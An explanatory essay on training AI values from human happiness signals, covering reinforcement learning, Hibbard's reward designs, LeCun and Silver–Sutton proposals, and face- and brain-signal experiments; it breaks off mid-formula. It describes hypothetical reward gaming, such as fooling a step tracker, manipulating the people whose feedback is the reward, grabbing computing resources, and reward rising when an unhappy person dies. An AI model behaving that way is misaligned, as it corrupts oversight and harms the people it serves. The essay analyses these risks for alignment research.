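# Human happiness as a learning target for AI values, and the values it leaves out

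## Reward, happiness and values

Value alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) to act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, splits it into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative part, which values to encode. Some researchers have made a proposal that bears on both parts, which is to have the machine learn its values from human happiness. The machine detects when people are happy or unhappy and is trained to act in ways that make them happier. It isn't told that kindness is good or that cruelty is bad, and has to learn this from the faces, voices and answers of the people around it. Whether this could work depends partly on how machines learn and partly on what "happiness" and "values" mean, since both words have several meanings.

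### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system learns behaviour from a numerical score, the reward, that follows its actions. Suppose a kitchen speaker plays jazz, pop or birdsong each morning, and a camera watches the one person who eats breakfast there. A smile brings the speaker's program a reward of +1, a frown −1 and a neutral face 0. The program keeps an estimate of how much reward each kind of music brings, and all the estimates start at zero. After breakfast it moves the estimate for whatever it has just played a little way towards the reward that came:

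new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

If jazz brings a smile on the first day, its estimate rises from 0 to 0.1. A second smile raises it to 0.19, and a frown on the third day lowers it to about 0.07. If jazz brings a smile on half the mornings it is played and a frown on a tenth, its estimate eventually stays around 0.4. On most mornings the program plays the music with the highest estimate. Occasionally it plays something else at random, because otherwise it might never learn that birdsong works better.

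Larger systems put a neural network in place of the three estimates, and they also look further ahead. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the usual aim of training as the largest expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9 and one reward a day, a smile a week later counts a little under half as much as one today. Planning far ahead matters a good deal when the reward comes from people. A program that plans over months might find ways to change the person, while one that considers only this morning's breakfast can do no better than pick the right music.

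The kitchen example involves three things that are easy to confuse. The learning target is what the designers want the system to promote, here the person's happiness. The signal is the observable evidence of the target that training uses, here the facial expression the camera records. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into a reward of +1, −1 or 0. A designer can get any of these wrong separately. Somebody who smiles politely through a headache gives a bad signal. If the rule set a frown at −10 instead of −1, the signal would be just as good, but the program would learn to avoid any music that sometimes annoys the person.

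The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested that when a user asks to get fitter, the reward could be a function of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objected that if "steps taken" means steps registered on a wearable tracker, the machine can increase its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, without making the user any fitter.

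In a game, the designer can write down the reward function, with a positive number for winning and a negative one for losing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this fails for language models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Developers instead use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people to compare outputs, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and use its predictions as the reward. The signal is a person's comparison, and the target is roughly what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this assumes a reward or utility function models human preferences well. A happiness proposal can keep nearly all of this machinery, but it replaces preference with happiness as the target.

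### Kinds of happiness

Philosophers use "happiness" in two senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). It can mean a state of mind, as "depression" does, or a life that goes well for the person living it. Calling someone happy in the second sense is a value judgement. A machine that reads faces is built to detect the state of mind, though its designers presumably care about whether people's lives go well.

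Four candidates for the target come up repeatedly:

- Momentary happiness is how good or bad a person feels at a given time.
- Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going.
- Flourishing is living well in a broad sense that includes relationships, purpose and abilities as well as good feelings.
- Preference satisfaction is getting what one wants. It need not involve any feeling at all: a woman who wants her book to outlive her may get her wish without ever knowing.

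The OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich countries that publishes guidelines for national surveys, similarly divides subjective well-being into affect (feelings, usually at a particular time), life evaluation, and eudaimonia, which it defines as a feeling that one is living well. This definition is narrower than flourishing. Someone can feel competent and purposeful while their health and friendships deteriorate, and a philosopher who believes that some things are good for people regardless of how they feel would say that this person is not flourishing.

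A mother whose baby has been screaming for an hour at three in the morning is about as unhappy in that moment as she will be all week. Yet when a survey asks on Sunday how her life is going, she answers nine out of ten and means it. On measures of flourishing, she has a new purpose and a new person to love, but poor health and no time for the piano. Her preferences conflict too, since she wants to sleep but also wanted this child very much. An AI trained to increase her momentary happiness would take over the night feeds, and she would thank it. But if she had asked it two years earlier whether to have a baby, its training would have favoured talking her out of it, assuming the bad nights outweigh the good hours. Training an AI to increase her life satisfaction would have favoured the opposite advice.

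She is an invented case, and surveys suggest that she is luckier than many parents. Hudde and Jacob (2025), in *Parenthood in Europe*, compared more than 43,000 people with and without children at home in 30 countries. Parents reported more meaning in life everywhere. Their life satisfaction depended on gender and circumstances, and tended to be lower than other people's where conditions were hard. In the Nordic countries, parents scored higher on both. *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, with 5,556 participants from ten nations, also found that parents reported slightly more meaning, but virtually the same feelings and life satisfaction as other people. These comparisons cannot establish how having a child affects anyone, but they make it likely that the choice among the candidates matters, because meaning and life satisfaction do not always rise and fall together.

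Feelings and life satisfaction can differ more sharply. Philosophers discuss the suffering artist who is miserable most of the time, does not much mind, and wholeheartedly affirms her life. They also discuss a deeply distressed person who keeps busy enough to have a mostly pleasant day, apart from occasional tearful breakdowns in quiet moments. A camera would detect the artist's misery well and the other person's distress poorly, and it would miss the artist's satisfaction altogether. Designers have already had to choose between feelings and life satisfaction as a target. In the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's slides *What is This Thing Called Love?*, machines learn to recognise happy faces, voices and body language, while *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) gives the target as "long-term life satisfaction".

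People's preferences also diverge from happiness, and they sometimes choose an option they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them higher subjective well-being. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allows about seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and less sleep. The two answers usually agreed, but the exceptions followed a pattern. People's expectations about purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices, even after accounting for how happy they expected to be.

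The reversals suggest that people want some things for reasons other than their own happiness. People are often wrong about what will make them happy, but such errors cannot explain why respondents chose against their own forecasts. The choices were hypothetical, and some respondents may have given the answer that sounded respectable, but that seems a less natural reading.

### Three senses of "values"

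The word "values" is also ambiguous. It can mean what a person judges important, what moves them to act, or what makes them happy or unhappy. These overlap heavily in most people's lives, so the differences are easy to miss.

Suppose Dana sincerely believes, and says when asked, that a famine abroad is the most important thing in the news. Whether she has a good weekend depends on how her football club does. She spends most of her evenings checking her work email, which she neither enjoys nor thinks important. Even with flawless data, a machine that learned her values by interviewing her would put the famine first, one that learned from her behaviour would put the email first, and one that learned from her facial expressions would put football first.

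A motivator is a consideration that moves a person to act or changes how they feel. The famine is barely a motivator for Dana, though she ranks it first when she reflects. Her feelings respond to what is near and vivid, as most people's do, and she might well wish they responded differently, so it would be hasty to call her a hypocrite.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin lists ways in which people treat things as valuable, including choices, desires, beliefs about what is good, dispositions to take pleasure, and the brain's own reward function, if it has one. Teaching a machine what humans value requires deciding which of these it should learn. Butlin tests each candidate by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. The human reward function does fairly well at first. Food and some kinds of company are innately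 rewarding, injury and illness are the reverse, and there is evidence that progress in learning is rewarding too, so a high-reward life would probably contain friendship and some knowledge. Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism, including the possibility that direct brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life.

The test is a sensible minimum, but it covers only what is good for the person who holds the values. Dana's concern about the famine is not about how her own life goes. A machine could give her an excellent life by Butlin's standard, with good friends, interesting work and a winning team, while doing nothing about the famine, which she considers most important.

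### The case for happiness as a target

One reason to choose happiness as a learning target, despite the many ways it can go wrong, is that it looks like common ground. *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* describes the pursuit of happiness as apparently universal, though more pronounced in modern societies. People who disagree about religion and politics still prefer comfort to agony and want their children to be happy. Another reason is hedonism, the philosophical view that well-being consists only of happiness. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) describes the intuition behind this view, which is that it is hard to see how something could have affected me if I never feel its impact.

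Another attraction is that people show how happy they are without being asked. A baby cries long before it can state a preference. Adults laugh, slump and snap at each other, and a machine could learn from this without interrupting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that answers to even very simple questions about happiness correlate with smiling and with friends' reports. How far such measures can be trusted, however, is a large subject in itself.

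Using happiness as the target also means that nobody has to write a list of values. Any explicit list would leave things out, and whoever wrote it would be imposing it on people who disagree. Gabriel argues that even great confidence in a single moral theory would not solve this problem, because other people would still hold different beliefs. Happiness seems to offer a way around it, because the machine will learn from each person what matters to them, such as music for one and prayer for another.

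Measuring happiness might also correct some faults of preferences. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Positive Alignment* that users may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to real understanding. A machine that checked how people were doing a year later could detect that flattery had harmed them, at least if the harm had made them unhappy. Gabriel warns that people in poverty or under discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment, so that their preferences understate what they are owed. Measuring life satisfaction may not correct this fault, because people can also come to judge their lives by very low standards.

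The argument about the list is also weaker than it looks. A designer who chooses happiness makes a substantial value judgement that Dana's famine should matter to the machine only to the extent that it causes unhappiness in people the machine can observe. That may be acceptable if the machine observes the starving as well as Dana, but the designer should still justify the choice to everyone else.

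Three questions therefore need answers before happiness could serve as the target. The first is whether a machine can learn it safely when the machine receives only a signal and may be able to alter the people who produce that signal. The second is whether happiness covers what matters, including values that many people sincerely hold but that barely affect their mood. The third is whose happiness counts. Counting only Dana's would be too narrow, but counting everyone's requires a rule for combining the happiness of different individuals and a decision about whether to include animals, which can also suffer.

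## Proposals to reward machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed a detailed version of the idea between 2001 and 2008 in a magazine column, several papers and some mailing list posts. He revised it during that time, mostly to address ways a simpler happiness reward would go wrong. Other AI researchers have since proposed designs that resemble parts of his, usually with happiness as one signal among several. A few groups have also trained small systems on people's faces or brain activity.

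### Hibbard's design

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, started from Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to injure people and require it to obey them. He thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". So he proposed designing the machine's motives instead. Animals learn from built-in rewards such as food and the absence of pain, and a machine could learn in the same way from human happiness. Hibbard called this motive love. He proposed to build it in three steps:

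1. Engineers train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. They build the result into a more capable machine as its reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.
3. The capable machine learns to predict how happy people will be in the future, and these predictions also serve as reward. It can learn to predict health and wealth too, and use them in the same way.

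The third step deals with delayed rewards, a problem that did not arise for the kitchen speaker, whose reward came within minutes. Suppose a machine tutors a boy in fractions. He scowls through the lessons, but fifteen years later he is glad that he can do the job he wanted. A program that credits each reward to whatever it did just beforehand would learn to stop teaching fractions. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Hibbard's 2002 paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, proposed to solve it with a simulator. The machine runs through the lessons and the boy's later life in its model of the world, where fifteen years take a moment, and learns from the simulated result. Hibbard thought that human consciousness does the same job when people think ahead about a chess game or a problem in their lives,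 though the design does not depend on his being right about that.

Hibbard also relied on the simulator to turn a crude signal into something like human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that huge numbers of tiny smiling mannequins would satisfy such a reward. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine's model would connect happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger, abuse and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts from touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and grows into a rich set of values as the baby learns more about her.

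A good model would probably contain those connections, since they are real and easy to observe. It would also contain every other cause of the signal, including those Hibbard would not have wanted the machine to use, which his critics have focused on. But even if the machine learned his list perfectly, the list would still be limited because, like Butlin's test, it covers only what is good for the person concerned. It leaves out unpleasant truths and justice for strangers.

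The machine could learn some values through its education. People's interests conflict, and Hibbard expected human teachers to show the first machines how to balance them. The reward would lead the machines to try to please these teachers and so learn well from them, so Hibbard thought it important that the teachers be sane and have good will towards other people. That is sensible, but the machine would then learn about fairness partly from the opinions of a few selected people, and a happiness reward was supposed to make relying on such opinions unnecessary.

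### The refinements

In his 2001 column, Hibbard took a mother's love for her children as his model, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He noticed that such love usually includes wanting to be with the people one loves, and that a powerful machine with this desire might force its company on people who would rather be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to be good company but gain nothing by intruding. In most of his later refinements, he likewise takes a plausible reward, finds the behaviour it would encourage by mistake, and changes the reward.

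#### Life satisfaction and the long term

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) narrowed the target from happiness in general to long-term life satisfaction, as opposed to immediate pleasure. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's observation that people who strive for pleasure tend not to find happiness, while people with some purpose outside their own pleasure do. He considered a complex formula for well-being instead, but thought that letting people express their own well-being through their happiness respected their freedom better.

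Life satisfaction, the new target, fits the original signal rather badly, since the tired mother's face would not show that she rates her life nine out of ten. A machine could infer her life satisfaction from a model of her, or ask her, but the recogniser from the first step would not be enough.

Hibbard also wanted a discount rate that gives heavy weight to the long term. Suppose a man with a bad hip could do exercises that would make him one point less happy for ten weeks and one point happier for the hundred weeks after that. If the machine multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each week of delay, the ten bad weeks subtract about 6.5 points and the hundred good weeks add only 3.5, so the machine lets him skip the exercises. At 0.99, the bad weeks subtract about 9.6 points and the good weeks add 57, so it gets him to exercise. Both machines are rewarded for his happiness and predict the same future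 for him. The second is better for his hip, but its greater weight on the future also gives it a reason to override what he wants this week because of a prediction about next year that could be wrong.

#### Extra weight on unhappiness

A machine that adds up everyone's happiness will sacrifice a few people if enough others gain. Imagine ten people who all score 7 out of 10. If nine of them made the tenth do all their unpleasant work, the nine could each rise to 8 while the tenth fell to 1, and the average would rise to 7.3. To prevent this tyranny of the majority, Hibbard proposed in 2005 that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people. He borrowed the principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. A machine following this rule would reject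 the arrangement, because the lowest score falls from 7 to 1.

Three years later, *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) proposed a milder rule, asking only that unhappiness weigh more heavily than happiness. It gave no figure, but if, for example, every point below 5 counts three times, the tenth person's fall counts as 14 points (two for the drop from 7 to 5, and twelve for the drop from 5 to 1). That outweighs the nine points that the others gain, but if fifteen people gained instead of nine, the machine would favour the arrangement again. Under any fixed weight, the gains of a large enough majority can outweigh one person's loss, which Rawls's principle does not allow. A designer who chose the milder rule would therefore have to decide how many people's small pleasures can justify one person's misery.

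The roboticist Thomas Kingsford later gave the same idea a mathematical form. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, adds up each person's rewards over time, passes each total through a function f, and then adds the results:

R′ = f(R₁) + f(R₂) + … + f(Rₙ)

In Kingsford's example, f is roughly a straight line near zero. Above zero it rises more and more slowly, so extra satisfaction for people who already have plenty counts for little. Below zero it falls more and more steeply, so relieving severe suffering counts for a lot. Kingsford suggests that societies could argue about the shape of f. This would at least put the disagreement in the open, but it also implies that the machine can't learn from people's happiness how to combine it.

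#### Relearning who is human and what they feel

In Hibbard's 2001 proposal, engineers would build the finished recogniser permanently into the machine. By 2005 he wanted the machine to keep relearning how to recognise people and their expressions, as people do with those they live with. This was partly a reply to critics who had raised the example of smiling dolls. He also expected technology to change people's bodies and brains, so a recogniser trained on the faces of 2001 might fail on people whose faces had changed.

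A machine that can revise its idea of a happy human being needs a way to tell whether a revision is correct. In 2008 Hibbard proposed rewarding the machine for agreeing with the general consensus of how people classify one another. That would work well for dolls, because hardly anyone mistakes them for people. It would be less reliable for human beings whom most of their neighbours regard as less than human, as majorities often have. Hibbard worried a great deal about xenophobia and hoped that his machines would reduce it, but a machine that relied on consensus to learn who counts as human could learn the majority's xenophobia.

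#### No interests of its own

Hibbard thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest, because people would not understand its thoughts well enough to notice when its interests conflicted with theirs. In the 2002 paper he accepted that some interests would develop anyway. For instance, a machine that values human happiness will also value more accurate predictions, because they help it make people happy. He argued that such interests would be safe because they derive from human interests and remain subordinate to them.

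Hibbard's later papers are more cautious. A machine could improve its predictions by taking over more and more computers, along with electricity and land that people need. In 2005 he therefore added a rule that a machine should increase its computing resources only when its simulations predict that the better accuracy will produce a net increase in human happiness. The rule has a gap, because the machine makes this prediction using the same simulations that the extra resources are meant to improve.

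#### From humans to minds

Hibbard's early texts focus on humans. In those from 2001 and 2002, machines must love "all humans", and in 2005 they must still value the long-term well-being of all humans. The wording changed in 2008, when he wrote that a mind with much more than normal human intelligence must value the life satisfaction of "all other intelligent minds". The wording in his slides with the same title as the 2008 text is "all intelligent minds".

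The change follows from the subject of the 2008 paper. Hibbard expected some people to enlarge their brains or move their minds into computers, and he wanted a social contract that bound them as well as the machines. In return for superhuman intelligence, they would have to accept the same concern for everyone else. A contract that protected only humans would be hard to apply once the line between humans and machines blurred. The new wording doesn't settle how intelligent a mind has to be, so it is unclear whether a dog would qualify. It could also give a machine a new way to raise its score, by creating minds that are easy to satisfy.

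Hibbard called the details "tricky" and expected democratic politics to decide the values of machines, with regulation like that for cars and household chemicals. In 2012 he conceded that the 2001 design had contained an error.

### Five people and a death

From the start, Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because this could reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose five people score 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2 on a happiness scale from 0 to 10, for an average of 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4. If the unhappiest person dies, the average rises to 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5, though none of the survivors is happier. To achieve the same 1.1-point increase by helping people, the machine would have to raise the five scores by a total of 5.5 points.

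Hibbard proposed in 2005 to keep people in the calculation after they die, at the lowest possible score. The average is then 30 ÷ 5 = 6.0, and the death costs the machine 0.4. The same correction matters even more for the rule that looks only at the least happy person:

| Rule | Before the death | After the death | Does it reward the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the living | 6.4 | 7.5 | Yes |
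| Average, with the dead at 0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | No |
| Lowest score among the living | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Lowest score, with the dead at 0 | 2 | 0 | No |

Hibbard took a principle from Rawls to protect the worst-off person, but without the correction, it would reward the machine even more for that person's death.

Adding the scores instead of averaging them avoids the problem only if no score can be negative. On the original scale, the total falls from 32 to 30 when the unhappiest person dies, which lowers the machine's reward. But if 5 is neutral and anything lower counts as negative, the five people score +3, +3, +2, +2 and −3, and the total rises from 7 to 10 when the unhappiest dies. Counting the dead at −5, the bottom of the new scale, brings it down to 5. Hibbard's correction works in each of these cases because nobody can score lower alive than dead.

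Scoring the dead as 0 causes a problem when combined with a strict rule of maximising the lowest score. Once anyone has died, the lowest score stays at 0 however much the machine does for the living, so the machine has no reason to act. Hibbard saw a related problem with inconsolably unhappy people, who might keep the machine from serving anyone else. He wrote that this should be avoided, and hoped that a superintelligent machine would find nobody inconsolable. The milder weighting of 2008 avoids the deadlock because helping a living person always raises the overall score a little. Comparing the next-lowest scores whenever the lowest ones are tied would also avoid it.

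The correction, which Hibbard introduced to prevent killing, also builds in answers to some hard moral questions. He wanted machines always to see death as something to avoid, so a machine that followed his rule would never help a dying woman in agony to end her life, however clearly and persistently she asked. The rule could also discourage births if the machine averages over everyone who has ever lived. A child may have eighty happy years but will count as 0 forever afterwards, so a machine that gives most weight to the distant future might get more reward by discouraging people from having children. This problem would disappear if people stopped dying, which Hibbard thought technology might make possible. Designers can't tell from a happiness signal whether these effects are acceptable, because the answer depends on what they believe about death and about people who do not yet exist.

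### Later versions

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a plan for machines that learn and reason more like animals and people do. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* describes an architecture of six modules. One perceives the world, another predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module rates those results. The machine looks for actions with a low predicted cost. Part of the cost module is fixed in advance and is similar to Hibbard's built-in reward, except that the machine minimizes it. LeCun lists perceiving joy in nearby humans among the things that could lower this cost, which is meant to motivate empathy. Steven Byrnes quotes LeCun's description of the fixed part in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and argues that nobody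 yet knows how to design it so that the machine turns out kind.

Besides human joy, LeCun's scheme rewards the machine for exploring new situations and for having a full energy supply. The energy drive gives the machine an interest of its own, which Hibbard considered very dangerous, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh it against human joy. The joy drive also responds only to nearby people, whereas Hibbard's machine would observe billions.

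In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, also compared AI to a mother. Fortune (2025) reported that he proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby. Hibbard had used the mother mainly as a model of how to divide attention among children with different needs, while Hinton was more concerned with why something more powerful than people would look after them at all.

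LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had advocated for years. According to The Decoder, he wanted AI systems to pursue only the objectives that people give them, within built-in guardrails that include empathy, subservience to humans and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Empathy would limit how a machine may carry out tasks set by people, so this design relies much less on a happiness signal. If the machine misreads a face, it may carry out a legitimate task rudely or drop it for no reason, but it won't reorganise someone's life to make them look happier. LeCun has continued to argue for planning with a predictive model of the world, most recently with the technology executive James Manyika in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, where he describes specifying a desired state and computing the steps to reach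 it.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton object that developers usually train language models on people's judgements of an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert may think a cake recipe looks good, but people find out whether it is by eating the cake. Silver and Sutton want to train models on such consequences, which they call grounded rewards. Their examples include how tasty somebody found a cake, how tired they felt after exercise and how much their head hurt. A longer list of possible signals includes pleasure and pain, as well as profit, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and many others.

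In the proposed design, a neural network chooses and combines reward signals to suit the user's request, and the user's satisfaction is then used to adjust the network. Systems would therefore not all maximise pleasure. A Spanish tutor, for example, might earn reward from a student's exam results. If her marks improve but she tells the tutor she has come to dread the lessons, the network could start to give weight to how long she chats with her Spanish neighbours. The exam results and conversations provide plenty of training data, and her occasional complaints keep the tutor's goals roughly in line with what she wants.

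Silver brought this closer to Hibbard on Google DeepMind's podcast on 10 April 2025. The presenter, Hannah Fry, had pointed out that a system told to minimise her resting heart rate could bring it to zero. Silver answered that a system could have the overall goal of supporting human well-being and could understand people's "distress signals" and "happiness signals". In the thought experiment of a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips, he said, his system would change what it was optimising as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He added that making this safe would take a great deal of research, and that the field could not yet do it.

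Silver and Sutton note that one can also treat the user's feedback as the system's overall objective, and the other signals as means to it. Happiness would then be the reward itself, not only a correction to it. A system that became good enough at pursuing that objective would have the same reason as Hibbard's machine to influence the feedback, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. Correction by distress also works best when harm comes slowly, somebody notices it, and it can be undone. The Spanish student will notice that she dreads her lessons, but she will have no distress to report if her tutor has taught her comforting falsehoods about her country's history.

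Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company whose first funding round was about a billion dollars, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Other researchers share Hibbard's concern with the long term but don't use happiness as a reward. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a three-year, US$3.6 million project on how to design AI that supports people's well-being over time and not just their satisfaction in the moment.

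### Experiments with faces and brains

Nobody can yet test Hibbard's design as a whole, but researchers have trained small systems on some of the signals he had in mind. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) wanted to reduce how often a person has to correct a machine such as a prosthetic hand. In their simulated task, a program chose a grip for an object and then moved towards it. A person watched the screen and pressed a button whenever the program did something wrong. Each press gave the program a reward of −5 and sent it back to choose again. All other rewards were zero.

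The researchers compared two programs. One received the identity of the object and of the current grip. The other received only the positions of 23 points around the person's eyebrows and mouth, tracked by a webcam, and learned which expressions tended to come before a button press. In the harder version of the task, every round used an object that was new to the program. Over 15 rounds, the program without the webcam needed an average of 623.6 button presses, and the program with the webcam needed 137.4. The program with the webcam had learned to keep changing its grip until the person looked pleased before moving forward. In the easiest version, with only two grips, the program without the webcam did better.

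The result is striking but narrow. All the data came from one well-trained user, who did not know which program was running. The user had been told to be as expressive as possible, so the smiles were closer to deliberate signals than to spontaneous happiness. The reward always came from the button, and the program used the face to predict it. Other work has come closer to Hibbard's second step. According to Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, a 2018 system called DQN-TAMER treated decoded emotional states such as "happy" and "sad" as positive and negative reward.

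One reason for trying brain signals is that some people can't move their faces, so a machine can't learn from their expressions. When people see a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, converted these responses into reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move an object around obstacles. The arm did much better than one that received only the sparse reward for the task, and about as well as one with a detailed, handwritten reward function.

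A similar experiment, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), varied the weight given to the brain signal. With the task reward alone, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. Adding the brain signal at a weight of 0.3 raised this to 37%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14%. Results varied widely around these averages, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, this pattern would be expected from a noisy signal, which can help a machine that has other evidence of success but can mislead it when weighted too heavily, and Hibbard's design would give happiness all the weight.

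Santaniello and colleagues tried a slower signal, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, measured with near-infrared light. They used recordings from 21 people aged 19 to 27 who had either watched a simulated robot arm pick up and place a cube or steered it themselves. Decoders of the kind developed in the group's earlier *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) estimated from the recordings how good each of the arm's movements had been. The researchers then used these estimates in three ways to train a new arm.

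Adding the brain signal to the reward made almost no difference. The arm improved modestly when the signal influenced which past experiences it practised most. It improved most when the signal adjusted the arm's estimates of how much reward each action would bring, which are like the kitchen program's estimates for jazz and birdsong. This advantage shrank when the researchers added errors to the decoder's output, so the improvement probably came from the signal. It is less clear what the signal meant, because the decoders learned from labels produced by a near-optimal control program. Those labels recorded whether a movement was good for the task, regardless of what the participant thought of it. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work capture people's preferences more directly.

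In tasks like these, researchers can check whether the cube is in the right place, so they can tell whether a signal helped without relying on the signal itself. When the goal is for people to live satisfying lives, the signal is most of the evidence anyone has. The programs could also influence the people whose faces and brains they were learning from only by doing the task well or badly. They couldn't flatter or frighten those people, or hide the truth from them. The experiments therefore give good reason to think that faces and brain activity carry information a machine can learn from, but hardly any reason to think that a machine with more freedom would use it well.

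Kingsford's Social Reward Function, designed with more freedom in mind, is intended for robots that live and work among people. It combines estimates of emotion from faces and voices into a continuous score. He tested it on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube videos of interviews, debates, people crying and similar scenes. Each clip had a human rating from −2 to +2 for how strongly a robot should be rewarded if it had caused what the clip showed. The function's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with these ratings, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Kingsford had planned to try the function with real robots, but COVID restrictions prevented this, and no robot was trained with it.

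Many of the errors were on neutral clips of excited or forceful people. For example, the function mistook a comedian's aggressive delivery for anger. Kingsford also mentions people who grimace through hard exercise that they enjoy, or that they dislike but know is good for them. He hopes that a robot that plans far enough ahead will accept the grimaces for the sake of later happiness. He acknowledges that a robot might score well without pleasing anybody, such as by constantly surprising people or making them laugh nervously.

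## What happiness measures record and what they miss

Kingsford's function estimates happiness from faces and voices. A machine could instead ask people how they feel or how their lives are going, or predict their answers from what is happening to them. All of these signals are useful in research, where errors in individual scores tend to cancel out across thousands of people. Errors are less likely to cancel out when a machine learns only from the few people it lives with, and the machine may even learn to cause errors that raise its reward.

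### Faces

A camera records movements of the facial muscles, which software can classify using psychologists' standard code. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit photographs, but less than 83% of the time on pictures from everyday life. Newer software has probably narrowed that gap, but even perfect software would not establish what the movements mean.

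Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including happiness, that many people believe have characteristic facial expressions. The largest analysis they cite pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the strength of the expected expression correlated at only 0.31 with measures of the emotion, and people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes. These averages cover all six emotions, and happiness may be one of the easier ones to see. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, happiness was one of only three emotions out of thirteen that actors portrayed with moderate reliability.

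People also smile for reasons other than happiness. Psychologists have often treated a smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of real joy. Barrett and colleagues report that people can produce this smile deliberately, and often do so to show friendliness or submission. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did. An AI that used these smiles to measure happiness would therefore have tracked social interaction more closely than enjoyment of the win.

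Faces may carry more information than these studies capture. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A machine that learned one person's habits and took the situation into account might do much better than the averages above. But it would need to learn from examples in which someone already knew what the person felt. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure that reliably identifies an emotion, so researchers mostly check faces against what people say they feel. It's therefore hard to see how anyone could show that reading a face is more accurate than asking, though it may be more convenient.

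### Reports of momentary feeling

In experience sampling, researchers repeatedly ask people during their daily lives how they feel at that moment. This avoids some errors of memory. For example, people remember a painful medical procedure as less unpleasant if it ends with an extra, milder stretch, even though the pain lasts longer.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, used a faster version of the method to study what makes the answers rise and fall. They had 26 people play 150 rounds of a game. In each round, the players chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. Every two or three rounds, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this formula to each player's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

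happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

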